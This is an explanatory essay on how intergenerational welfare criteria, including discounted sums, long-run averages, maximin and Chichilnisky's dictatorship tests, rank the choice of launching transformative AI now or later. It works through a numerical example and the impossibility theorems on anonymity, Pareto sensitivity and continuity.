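# Welfare criteria that neglect present or future generations in decisions about transformative AI

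## How a welfare criterion judges a decision about transformative AI

A welfare criterion ranks policies by the wellbeing they give to each generation. Economists and philosophers use such criteria for decisions whose effects outlast the people who make them, usually in climate policy and lately also in artificial intelligence. The choice of criterion matters because common criteria can produce completely different rankings from the same facts. Depending on the criterion, the interests of people alive today or those of people who will live centuries from now can settle almost every question.

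Transformative AI means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Economists define it slightly differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) require machines that perform every such task better than humans and without human help. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who organised a 2025 conference on the subject, asked contributors to assume something like millions of AI systems, each at or above the level of the brightest humans in nearly every field and ten to a hundred times as fast (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). When Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026, the economic transformation had not yet happened. The arrival dates they gathered from forecasters, models and a survey of AI researchers ranged from 2027 to 2047.

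### Why the decision divides generations

A successful launch of transformative AI could greatly benefit people now alive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years, or about 1,400 if new medicine held everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Growiec and Prettner think that income growth could approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, 20 to 30 per cent a year, compared with the 1.75 per cent they assume for an economy in which human decisions remain the bottleneck.

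The same launch could kill everyone. There is no precedent from which to calculate the probability, and the expert guesses that Growiec and Prettner collected vary widely. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the probability of human extinction at zero, his colleague Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 per cent, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at close to 100 per cent. The heads of several leading AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 per cent.

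Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die in the meantime, just as some 170,000 people die every day of age, illness and other causes while AI is delayed. The comparison fits people alive now much better than people born long after the launch, who cannot die while waiting for it. A twenty-year delay might deprive a 70-year-old today of every benefit that AI could bring. Someone born in 2150 would lose little or nothing from the delay, and would gain if it made the launch safer, because a failed launch would mean that person never lives.

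Later generations cannot vote or spend money to influence decisions made now. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), protection against catastrophe is a public good across both generations and countries, so markets and governments are likely to supply far too little of it.

The conflict arises only if waiting lowers the risk. If the risk were fixed, a delay would help nobody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In his earlier essay, he judged that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. This is an informed opinion, and no one has measured the effect. His company, Anthropic, has acted on it in a small way by putting off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic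 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei nevertheless opposes a full stop because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

### From a policy to a ranking

An analyst applies a welfare criterion to such a conflict in three steps. The first is to list each generation's wellbeing under a policy. This list is called a utility stream. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, writes it as (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), where uₜ is the wellbeing of generation t. The list usually has no end because nobody knows in advance which generation will be the last.

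Next the analyst applies the criterion to the stream. Many criteria produce a score, using a formula that economists call a social welfare function. The formula might add up the entries or take the lowest one. Other criteria produce only a ranking, called a social welfare ordering. For any two streams, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. A ranking is enough to make a decision, and some orderings cannot be represented by any score.

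The last step is to compare the policies and choose the one the criterion ranks highest. Economists often imagine this being done by a social planner, a decision-maker who applies one criterion on behalf of everyone. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) opens with the question of how such a planner should weigh the present generation's welfare against that of future ones. Growiec and Prettner's planner compares total welfare with and without transformative AI and asks how much extinction risk the faster growth would justify. The planner is a device for working out what a criterion recommends, not a forecast of how the decision will be made. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the real decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble.

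Because a launch may succeed or fail, the planner also needs a way to account for chance. The usual method is to calculate expected wellbeing by multiplying the wellbeing in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results.

### A running example

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Each generation lasts 30 years, and the population stays constant. A generation without transformative AI has a wellbeing of 0.5. After a successful launch, every generation has 0.9, and after a failed one, everyone has 0, including people who would otherwise have been born later. Growiec and Prettner similarly let utility drop to zero at death.

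The planner can choose among three policies. LAUNCH NOW has a 20% risk of failure, so every generation has an expected welfare of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. WAIT ONE GENERATION cuts the risk to 5%. The first generation stays at 0.5, and each later one has an expected welfare of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. NEVER leaves everyone at 0.5.

| Policy | Risk of failure | First generation | Each later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
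| LAUNCH NOW | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| WAIT ONE GENERATION | 5% | 0.5 | 0.855 |
| NEVER | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first generation does best if the planner launches now, while every later generation does best if the planner waits. Compared with launching now, waiting lowers the first generation's expected welfare by 0.22 and raises each later generation's by 0.135. NEVER gives every generation lower expected welfare than LAUNCH NOW.

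The split does not depend on the exact figures. People in the first generation gain from an immediate launch as long as 0.9 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.5, where p is the risk of failure, which means any risk below about 44%. A larger benefit from success would raise that limit. Later generations gain from waiting whenever it lowers the risk at all. The generations agree only if the risk is too high for the first generation or if waiting does not reduce it. At Hinton's even odds, an immediate launch would give the first generation just 0.45, so its members would also prefer to wait. If waiting did not make the launch safer, later generations would have no reason to prefer it.

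The 0.72 in the table is an average, and no generation would live at that level. After an immediate launch, either every generation has 0.9 or every generation has 0, because a single event decides for all of them. A criterion that adds up wellbeing gives the same answer whether wellbeing is averaged within each generation and then added, or added within each outcome and then averaged. But the order can change the ranking under a criterion that scores a stream by its worst-off generation. Applied to the averages in the table, that criterion ties WAIT ONE GENERATION with NEVER at 0.5. Applied to the outcomes themselves, it gives waiting a score of 0.5 if the later launch succeeds and 0 if it fails, for an average of 0.475, so NEVER ranks higher. This is why the Global Priorities Institute asks for an account of decisions under uncertainty in addition to a welfare criterion.

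### Three ways to neglect a generation

A criterion can fail a generation by giving its wellbeing little or no weight. The familiar example is discounting, which gives wellbeing less weight because it comes later. Nakamura repeats the economist Nicholas Stern's calculation that, with a discount of 1% per period, the wellbeing of people 100 periods ahead counts for only about 37% of its actual value. A criterion can also give too little weight to early generations. Nakamura's own criterion ranks streams of wellbeing by their long-run average, which no single generation can change. In the example, that average is 0.855 for waiting and 0.72 for launching now, and the average for waiting would still be 0.855 if the wait reduced the first generation's wellbeing to zero.

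A criterion can leave people out entirely without discounting the future. Bostrom's analysis takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people. He leaves for later work the impersonal perspective, which extends to all possible future generations. A criterion limited to existing people can give full weight to the welfare in 2100 of a child alive today, and no weight to a child born next year. In the example, it counts only the first entry in each stream, so LAUNCH NOW wins by 0.72 to 0.5.

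A generation can also be counted at full weight and still lose every time, because the others outnumber it. Suppose the planner follows the total view, which adds up wellbeing and counts every life equally whenever it occurs. Over two generations, launching now gives a total of 1.44 and waiting gives 1.355. Over three, waiting leads by 2.21 to 2.16, and its lead grows with every generation after that. With seven or more generations, the planner would wait even if waiting left the first with nothing, because the six later generations would together gain at least 0.81, more than the 0.72 the first could expect from a launch.

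Whether this last case counts as neglect is open to dispute. Everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and a minority that is outweighed in a fair count has not obviously been wronged. The worry is that if the number of future people has no limit, no loss to the people alive now, however severe, could change the answer. Economists have precisely defined this problem and the reverse one, in which losses to future people cannot change the answer, and they call both dictatorship.

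Fixing one of these faults does little to fix the others. Abolishing the discount does nothing for people whom the criterion never counted, and counting them does little if their weight is close to zero. If they are counted at full weight, they can outnumber the present generation. The choice of criterion also affects more than the launch date, including which problems researchers work on. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, advises them to settle their view of discounting before they pick a problem, because a zero discount on future wellbeing may lead them to work on extinction, whereas a priority for present generations may lead them to work on improving the lives of people already here.

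### What the example leaves out

In the example, only AI can end the stream. In reality, a war or an engineered pandemic might end it during the wait, and then delay would harm later generations as well. Bostrom adds that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce such dangers. Growiec and Prettner note that even a small constant risk makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity's expected lifespan is then one divided by the yearly risk. At one chance in a thousand per year, that is 1,000 years, or about 33 of the example's generations.

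According to the Global Priorities Institute, most economic work on welfare criteria assumes a fixed, finite population, although many policies change how many people there will be. If the population grows, a criterion that multiplies each generation's average wellbeing by its size gives later generations more weight, while a criterion that uses only the average does not.

Outcomes would also differ within a generation. Among people alive now, the old and the gravely ill have the most to lose from a delay, while a healthy child could wait 30 years and still benefit. The example therefore overstates how much the young would lose by waiting, and most people would lose far less from the delay of a year or two that Amodei discusses than from one of 30 years. Gains from a successful launch could be just as uneven. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.2 million American workers are highly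 exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. They also cite a separate analysis in which workers in countries that import AI lose both jobs and purchasing power. Even with an average of 0.9, many people could end up below 0.5.

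## Testing a criterion for neglect of the present or the future

When generations' interests conflict, any criterion will go against the interests of some generation, so a criterion that favours launching now, or waiting, is not necessarily unfair. To show that a criterion neglects a generation, an analyst needs a definition of neglect that can be checked against the criterion's formula.

The economist Chichilnisky (1996) offered two tests in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*. She had in mind problems such as climate change and vanishing forests, where people bear the costs now and the benefits may take a century to arrive. At a discount rate of 5% a year, she wrote, the whole world's output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, so nobody should pay more than the price of an apartment to prevent the destruction of the earth at that date. Her figure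 is too low. Discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so an output of $100 trillion would be worth about $6 billion today, which is still very little for a year of the world's output. The calculation discounts output, whereas her tests concern wellbeing.

Chichilnisky took the word "dictatorship" from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. In that theory, a dictator is a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. In her version, the dictator is a period of time, either the present or the future.

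### Cut-offs, tails and the two dictatorships

Both definitions depend on splitting streams in two. The K-th cut-off of a stream keeps the first K entries and replaces the rest with zeros. The K-th tail replaces the first K entries with zeros and keeps the rest. For LAUNCH NOW, the cut-off after two generations is (0.72, 0.72, 0, 0, …). For WAIT ONE GENERATION, the tail after two generations is (0, 0, 0.855, 0.855, …). Adding them gives (0.72, 0.72, 0.855, 0.855, …), which matches LAUNCH NOW for the first 60 years and WAIT ONE GENERATION afterwards.

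Write aᴷc for the stream that follows a through generation K and c from then on, and W for the criterion's score. The definitions are then:

- W is a dictatorship of the present if W(a) > W(b) exactly when there is some N such that W(aᴷc) > W(bᴷd) for every K > N and all streams c and d.
- W is a dictatorship of the future if W(a) > W(b) exactly when there is some N such that W(cᴷa) > W(dᴷb) for every K > N and all streams c and d.

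Under a dictatorship of the present, whenever one policy ranks strictly above another, there is a generation after which no changes to the two streams can overturn the ranking. Under a dictatorship of the future, replacing the first N generations of both streams, for any N, never changes which policy wins.

The phrase "for every K > N" in the 1996 wording avoids a problem in a later version of the definition. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) restates the dictatorship of the future so that a ranking need only survive changes made before some date. Every criterion meets that condition as literally worded, because the date can be that of the first generation, which leaves nothing to change.

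Chichilnisky requires a criterion to be neither kind of dictatorship, and adds two conditions. It must be complete, meaning it scores every possible stream and can therefore compare any two. It must also be Pareto-sensitive, meaning it ranks a policy higher if the policy helps some generation and harms none. She calls a criterion that meets all four conditions a sustainable preference.

### A discounted sum on the running example

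Suppose the planner discounts wellbeing at 3% a year. Over a 30-year generation, with continuous compounding, each generation gets 0.407 times the weight of the one before. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.593 for the first generation, 0.241 for the second, 0.098 for the third and 0.067 for all later generations together. LAUNCH NOW scores 0.72, because every generation has 0.72. WAIT ONE GENERATION scores 0.593 × 0.5 + 0.407 × 0.855 = 0.644.

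The test holds both wellbeing streams fixed up to some generation and changes the rest in the way least favorable to launching. Wellbeing runs from 0 to 1, so this gives every later generation 0 after an immediate launch and 1 after a wait. Launching still ranks above waiting if its accumulated lead by that point exceeds the combined weight of all later generations.

| Last generation kept | Lead of LAUNCH NOW up to that point | Combined weight of all later generations | Can new tails reverse the ranking? |
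|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.130 | 0.407 | Yes |
| Second | 0.098 | 0.166 | Yes |
| Third | 0.085 | 0.067 | No |
| Fourth | 0.079 | 0.027 | No |

If the opponent can change everything after the second generation, launching falls to 0.601 and waiting rises to 0.669, so the ranking reverses. If the opponent can change only what comes after the third generation, launching still ranks higher, at 0.671 to 0.654. Later cut-offs cannot reverse the ranking either, because the lead never falls below 0.075 while the weight of the remaining generations shrinks towards zero.

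So nothing that happens more than 90 years from now can change the recommendation to launch. Launching would rank higher even if it led to certain extinction in year 91 while waiting led to a perfect life for everyone from that year on.

The same argument works for any two streams and any constant positive discount rate. If one stream's discounted sum is higher by some amount, there is a generation after which the remaining weights add up to less than that amount. This holds whichever policy wins. At 1% a year, waiting has the higher discounted sum, 0.763 to 0.72, and no change after the eleventh generation, 330 years from now, could reverse that. The criterion is still a dictatorship of the present, even though it picks the policy that later generations would want.

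### Why wellbeing needs a ceiling

Without an upper limit on wellbeing, the opponent could always win, whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off after the third generation, the opponent could win by giving everyone later a wellbeing of 1.3 under the waiting policy and 0 under the other. With a cut-off after the tenth, the 1.3 would have to be about 600. The discounted sum would then pass the test because of hypothetical people hundreds of times better off than anyone on the present scale.

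Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), bases the ceiling on wellbeing on an older argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If wellbeing has no limit, streams can have arbitrarily high scores, which conflicts with the usual assumption that small changes in a stream change its score only slightly. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) describes a related problem for long-run criteria, using a score that adds a long-run term to a discounted one. If an economy can sustain arbitrarily high wellbeing, any positive weight on the long run makes the best attainable score infinite.

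Chichilnisky says that the ceiling is not restrictive, because the same preferences can be expressed on many different scales. That is true when one generation ranks its own possible lives. The ceiling matters more when a planner adds welfare across generations, because fitting an open-ended scale under it makes gains near the top count for less than equal gains near the bottom. Someone who believes a successful launch could make life a thousand times better than it is now would have to fit that whole improvement between 0.5 and 1. The choice of scale could then determine how much risk the planner accepts.

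### The long-run average

The long-run average is 0.72 for launching and 0.855 for waiting. If the first 1,000 generations, which cover 30,000 years, all had 0 under the waiting policy and 1 after an immediate launch, waiting would still average 0.854 over the first million generations and launching 0.720. Over longer periods, the averages would approach 0.855 and 0.72 again. The same would happen if the first billion generations were changed, so the long-run average is a dictatorship of the future.

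The criterion is also incomplete. Chichilnisky gives the example of two streams that alternate between blocks of ones and blocks of zeros, each block one generation longer than the last, with one stream at 1 whenever the other is at 0. Her version of the criterion compares averages over all sufficiently long periods that start sufficiently late. It cannot rank these two streams because, however long the period and however late it must start, the first stream has only ones and the second only zeros in some periods, and the reverse is true in others.

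A simpler average, counted from the first generation onwards, would tie these two streams at one half, but it fails on other streams. If each block is twice as long as the last, the running average swings between about one third and two thirds and never settles. Nakamura therefore proves his main result only for streams whose average settles. For the rest, he finds that the acceptable rankings depend on which set of axioms the planner adopts.

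### Seven criteria and how they fail

Chichilnisky tested seven criteria that economists had used or proposed, including one of her own from 1977, and none met all four of her conditions. The last column of the table adds the choice each criterion implies in the running example, based on each generation's expected wellbeing.

| Criterion | A stream ranks higher if … | Condition it fails | Choice in the example |
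|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | its total is larger after later wellbeing is marked down | No dictatorship of the present | LAUNCH NOW (at 3% a year) |
| Lim inf | the lowest level to which wellbeing keeps returning, however far ahead, is higher | No dictatorship of the future | WAIT |
| Long-run average | its average over ever longer periods is higher | No dictatorship of the future; completeness | WAIT |
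| Overtaking | from some generation on, its running total is never behind | Completeness | WAIT |
| Ramsey's distance from bliss | its shortfalls from the best possible level add up to less | Completeness | None |
| Rawlsian maximin | its worst-off generation is better off | Pareto sensitivity | LAUNCH NOW |
| Basic needs | it reaches a set minimum sooner, and stays there for good | Pareto sensitivity | Depends on the minimum |

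Only three of the seven criteria are dictatorships. The other four fail for reasons that have little to do with neglecting the present or the future.

Lim inf, short for limit inferior, can differ sharply from the long-run average. Suppose wellbeing is 0.9 in every generation except every thousandth, when a catastrophe reduces it to 0. The long-run average is 0.899, only slightly below 0.9, while the lim inf is 0. But removing the catastrophes from the first million generations would change neither value.

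The overtaking criterion ranks waiting above launching in the running example, because the total for waiting passes the total for launching at the third generation and stays ahead. But it cannot rank streams whose running totals keep exchanging the lead, such as (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Their totals are 0.5 against 0, then 0.5 against 1, then 1.5 against 1, and so on, so neither stream ever moves ahead permanently.

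The mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 criterion cannot rank the two options in the example. It compares their total shortfalls from the best possible level, which he called bliss, and both totals are infinite. If bliss is set at 1, an immediate launch leaves every generation 0.28 short, while waiting leaves the first generation 0.5 short and each later one 0.145 short. The total can be infinite even for a stream that climbs towards bliss. Chichilnisky gives the stream in which generation g has (g − 1)/g. Its shortfalls are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

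A planner, however, only needs to rank the available policies, and overtaking does that here. Chichilnisky demands more for two practical reasons. A criterion that often yields no choice is of little use for policy, and a numerical score lets economists calculate prices for cost-benefit analysis. Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, point out that demanding a numerical score also rules out the plain undiscounted sum, which treats generations equally. An analyst concerned only with neglect could reasonably keep overtaking on the list.

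Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off. Applied to expected wellbeing in the example, it chooses LAUNCH NOW, although people often expect it to favour caution. The worst-off generation has 0.72 under LAUNCH NOW and 0.5 under both other policies. Waiting makes the first generation the worst off, and under maximin no gain to later generations can make up for that. LAUNCH NOW also wins if the planner finds the worst-off generation in each outcome and then averages, because its score is still 0.72. A maximin planner would choose NEVER only by also assuming the worst about the launch itself, because a failed launch under either of the other policies would leave some generations at 0.

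Maximin is neither kind of dictatorship. Lowering the tail of LAUNCH NOW to zero would reverse the ranking, and so would raising the first generation's wellbeing under WAIT to 0.9. Maximin fails Chichilnisky's conditions because it ties WAIT with NEVER at 0.5, even though waiting harms nobody and raises every generation after the first from 0.5 to 0.855. Lexicographic maximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off generations, and so on. It would rank WAIT above NEVER, but Asheim and Ekeland note that no numerical score can represent it, so it also fails the conditions.

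How the basic needs criterion ranks policies depends on where the planner sets the minimum. At 0.6, an immediate launch meets the minimum from the first generation and waiting meets it from the second, so launching ranks higher. At 0.8, launching never meets it and waiting still does from the second generation, so waiting ranks higher. At 0.4, all three policies meet it from the first generation and tie, because gains above the minimum don't affect the ranking.

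### What failing a test means

A discounted sum responds to every generation but still counts as a dictatorship of the present, because the date after which changes can no longer reverse a ranking depends on the streams being compared. Suppose two streams, discounted at 3% a year, differ only in the tenth generation, which has 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The discounted sum ranks the first stream higher, and only after the eleventh generation can no change to the streams reverse that ranking. For launching and waiting, this was true after the third. Chichilnisky and colleagues write the cut-off date as a function of the two streams, so there is no fixed date after which people stop counting in every comparison.

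The complaint against discounting is therefore narrower than the word "dictatorship" suggests. The welfare of later generations can decide between options that are nearly tied for earlier generations. But once one option is clearly better for earlier generations, no harm to later ones, however large or lasting, can outweigh that advantage. This is still a serious fault when a decision might end humanity, because the harms are very large and permanent.

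Whether neglect of the far future is always a fault depends on why the weights fall. Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*, argues that moderate discounting for the chance that future people will never exist is not a dictatorship. His example is a date a trillion to the trillionth power years away. Almost certainly no one will be alive then, so he thinks people at that date should have almost no influence on today's decisions. He objects that Chichilnisky treats infinity improperly and gives people in "year infinity" more weight than their chance of existing justifies.

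Ng correctly points out that the test is limited because it examines only rankings, and two planners can reach identical rankings for different reasons. One may care less about people because they live later. The other may count everyone equally but believe that humanity faces a 3% chance of extinction every year. Both would give each generation's wellbeing 0.407 times the weight of the previous generation's, and both would fail the test, although only the first treats people worse because of when they are born.

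Chichilnisky and colleagues offer a partial reply. They interpret the weight on the infinite future as the probability that humanity never goes extinct, which would make it the weight the future is due rather than extra weight. But for their main result they assume that a natural disaster or the gradual brightening of the sun is certain to end human life at some point. If so, that probability is zero, and their criterion reduces to a sum discounted for extinction. They defend this sum as fair, but it is a dictatorship of the present by the 1996 definition.

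Both definitions also have trouble if humanity is certain to end, because they need an infinite future. If humanity will last exactly 1,000 generations, setting N at 1,000 leaves no later generations to replace, so no ranking changes. Every criterion, even an undiscounted sum, then counts as a dictatorship of the present. No criterion that ranks anything could be a dictatorship of the future, because replacing the first 1,000 generations replaces everyone.

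Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end but gives two reasons for modelling an infinite future. The first is that nobody knows when the end will come, and an infinite model avoids planning for one particular date. The second is a theorem about a renewable resource such as a forest. A planner who weighs a finite number of generations equally will keep the forest close to the condition that yields the highest wellbeing it can sustain forever, and will do so for a larger share of the period as the number of generations grows. Where a best plan exists under a criterion that passes her tests, it approaches that same condition, but a plan with a constant positive discount rate does not. This supports the infinite model as an approximation for forests, which managers can adjust year by year. The theorem does not cover a launch that might kill everyone at once.

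For a finite future, an analyst could use a numerical version of the test and calculate how much of the total weight falls after a given date, instead of looking for a generation after which nothing matters. Under the 3% discount, people living more than 90 years from now have 6.7% of the total weight. If 1,000 generations counted equally, those people would have 99.7%.

### What passing both tests guarantees

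A criterion passes the test for the present if there is even one imaginable pair of streams whose ranking can always be reversed by changing the welfare of later generations. That pair may be unrelated to the decision at hand.

A criterion that gives 1% of its weight to the long-run level of wellbeing and 99% to the 3% discounted sum passes both tests, as does any mixture in which both parts have positive weight. Chichilnisky used such a mixture to prove that her conditions are mutually consistent. In the running example, however, this criterion still recommends an immediate launch, and no change of tails beyond a certain generation reverses that ranking. Launching leads by about 0.075 on the discounted part, while changing the tails from a late enough generation can remove little more than 0.01, the weight on the long run. The long-run weight would have to exceed about 7% before distant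 generations could overturn the ranking.

According to Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, the economist Charles Perrings argued at a 2007 seminar that not knowing the long-run weight made her approach harder to apply. She replies that ordinary discounting also leaves the discount factor and the scale of wellbeing open. For a resource that overuse could wipe out, she proposes setting the weight equal to the value of a little more of the resource at the point where it only just escapes extinction. This method can set the weight for a fishery or a forest, given a model of how it grows, but not yet for AI, where the danger is a one-off risk and there is no stock to run down.

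Even a large long-run weight would leave some generations unprotected. In *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences*, Asheim objects that the two conditions protect the present and the infinite future but not the generations in between. In the mixture above, the fourth to the hundredth generations, who live between 90 and 3,000 years from now, share less than 7% of the weight. Increasing the long-run weight would reduce their share further, because the long-run level stays the same whatever happens to any finite number of generations. A policy could ruin life for all 97 of these generations and score only slightly lower, provided that conditions eventually recovered. The mixture also encourages delay. Asheim and Ekeland show that in a standard growth model no plan is best under such a mixture, because the planner can always improve the score by delaying a little longer whatever must be done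 for the infinite future.

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, propose a condition meant to protect every later generation. If the present generation makes a sacrifice that benefits all later generations equally, and is still better off than they are, the sacrifice must not make the stream rank lower. They construct a class of criteria that meet this condition and pass both of Chichilnisky's tests. Under these criteria, the wellbeing of the present counts only if the future is better off. The condition would protect descendants who are poorer than the present generation. It does not settle the running example, because waiting would leave the first generation at 0.5 and its descendants at 0.855.

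## Tests of equal treatment between generations, and why they conflict

The mixture that passes both dictatorship tests still gives the first generation about 59% of the total weight and the third about 10%. A stricter family of tests requires equal treatment, not merely some weight for each generation. Chichilnisky and colleagues quote two early statements of this idea: the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, and Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. Economists express equal treatment as a condition called anonymity and usually pair it with Pareto sensitivity. For infinite streams, these two conditions conflict with several other properties that economists would want in a criterion, even though both conditions look modest.

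### Anonymity and Pareto sensitivity

Anonymity requires that swapping the wellbeing of two generations leave the ranking unchanged. For example, the wellbeing streams (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.5, …), in which every later generation has 0.5, must tie because they differ only in which generation has 0.9. Repeated swaps can produce any reordering of finitely many generations, so all such reorderings must tie as well.

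Pareto sensitivity, one of Chichilnisky's four conditions, requires that (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) rank above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), because one generation gains and none loses.

A discounted sum fails anonymity. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the stream with the early good life scores 0.737 and the one with the later good life scores 0.597. The long-run average passes anonymity because swapping two generations' welfare does not change it, but it fails Pareto sensitivity because it is 0.5 with or without the good life. An undiscounted sum also fails Pareto sensitivity, because both totals are infinite. The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, passes both tests. The totals are eventually equal after a swap, and an improved stream's total stays permanently ahead of the original's.

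Anonymity is limited to finite reorderings because indifference to every infinite reordering would conflict with Pareto sensitivity. Suppose infinitely many generations have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare 0, and a planner raises one generation from 0 to 1. Infinitely many generations remain at each level, so an infinite reordering turns the old stream into the new one. A criterion indifferent to every infinite reordering would have to rank the two streams equally, while Pareto sensitivity ranks the new one higher.

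In the running example, the two tests together rule out NEVER, which is worse for everyone than LAUNCH NOW, but they don't settle the choice between launching and waiting. Waiting leaves one generation at 0.5, below anyone's level under launching, while launching leaves nearly all generations below 0.855, and reordering the generations changes neither fact. Overtaking selects waiting and lexicographic maximin selects launching, yet neither favours anyone because of when they live. Equal treatment alone therefore does not determine how large a sacrifice the first generation should make.

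### Small changes that reverse a ranking

The oldest of the impossibility results, from Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), is that no complete ranking of infinite streams is anonymous, Pareto-sensitive and continuous. Continuity requires that a ranking not jump when wellbeing changes very slightly. Diamond measured the distance between two streams by the largest difference for any single generation. Continuity here means that if a series of streams all rank no higher than stream a, and the series comes ever closer to stream b, then b also ranks no higher than a.

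Pareto sensitivity, anonymity and continuity cannot all hold, as the following example shows. In stream a, the first generation has 0 and the later generations have all the fractions between 0 and 1, one each, in any order. Stream b is identical except that the first generation has 1, so b must rank above a by Pareto sensitivity. Now reorder a so that the first generation gets 9/10, the generation that had 9/10 gets 8/10, the one that had 8/10 gets 7/10, and so on down to the one that had 1/10, which gets 0. Only ten generations have traded places, so by anonymity the new stream ties with a. Yet every generation is now within 1/10 of its level in b. Steps of 1/100 bring every generation within 1/100, and smaller steps bring the reordered streams arbitrarily close to b. Continuity then implies that b ranks no higher than a, which contradicts Pareto sensitivity.

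Diamond also considered a looser notion of closeness, in which two streams are close if they nearly agree for a long time. Here the conflict is immediate. Under anonymity, moving a single good life from the first generation to the thousandth or the millionth doesn't change the stream's ranking, but the later the life is moved, the closer the stream comes to one with no good life at all. This notion of closeness makes the distant future negligible from the start, so it is a poor basis for an argument against equal treatment.

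Economists have used this conflict to argue for discounting. Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, what he called the "strong argument" of Tjalling Koopmans: no complete ranking can satisfy the usual continuity and Pareto conditions unless it gives less weight to the far future. But the theorem shows only that one of the conditions must be dropped. It gives no reason to drop equal treatment rather than continuity, which is a much less obvious moral requirement.

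Giving up continuity need not cause practical problems. The argument above does not assume completeness, so overtaking must have such jumps too. In the running example, however, overtaking would still rank waiting higher even if the estimate for every generation under both policies were wrong by 0.06, because waiting's long-run lead of 0.135 is more than twice that error.

### Rankings without a score

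In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function assigning a real number to each infinite stream can be both anonymous and Pareto-sensitive. This holds even if each generation's wellbeing can take only two values, 0 and 1.

The proof constructs more gaps between scores than the number line can hold. It matches each fraction between 0 and 1 with a different generation. For every number r between 0 and 1, it defines a stream that assigns 1 to each generation whose fraction is below r and 0 to the rest. A second stream is the same except that one more generation is raised from 0 to 1. The second stream must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

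For any larger number s, the stream for s gives 1 to infinitely many generations that had 0 in the stream for r. By anonymity, one of these can take the place of the single generation that gains in the improved version for r, and the rest are further gains. The stream for s therefore scores above the improved version for r, so the gaps for different numbers never overlap. Each gap must then contain a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many values of r to number that way.

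This theorem implies that all of Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences fail anonymity, whatever weight they give the long run, because she required both a score for every stream and Pareto sensitivity.

A ranking can exist even when no numerical score can represent it, as lexicographic maximin shows. A simpler example is a ranking of pairs of real numbers that goes by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. A score would need a separate gap for every possible first number, and again there are too many gaps to fit on the number line.

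### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

The conflict seems to disappear if the ranking doesn't have to be continuous or assign scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can be both anonymous and Pareto-sensitive. He began with the comparisons that the two tests settle by themselves, in which some finite reordering of one stream is at least as good for everyone as the other stream and better for someone. He then used a general mathematical lemma to fill in the remaining comparisons consistently.

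The lemma guarantees that a way of filling them in exists, but doesn't provide one. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes another construction that makes the difficulty easier to see. The construction compares the totals of two streams after one generation, after two, and so on, and ranks one stream higher if it leads at a "large" set of these points. Overtaking could not rank the streams (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), because the first leads after every odd number of generations and the second after every even number. To rank them with this construction, the planner must decide whether the odd or the even numbers count as large, although nothing about people's wellbeing favours either answer. The planner must also make a similar decision for every other way of dividing the numbers, and all these decisions must be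 consistent with one another.

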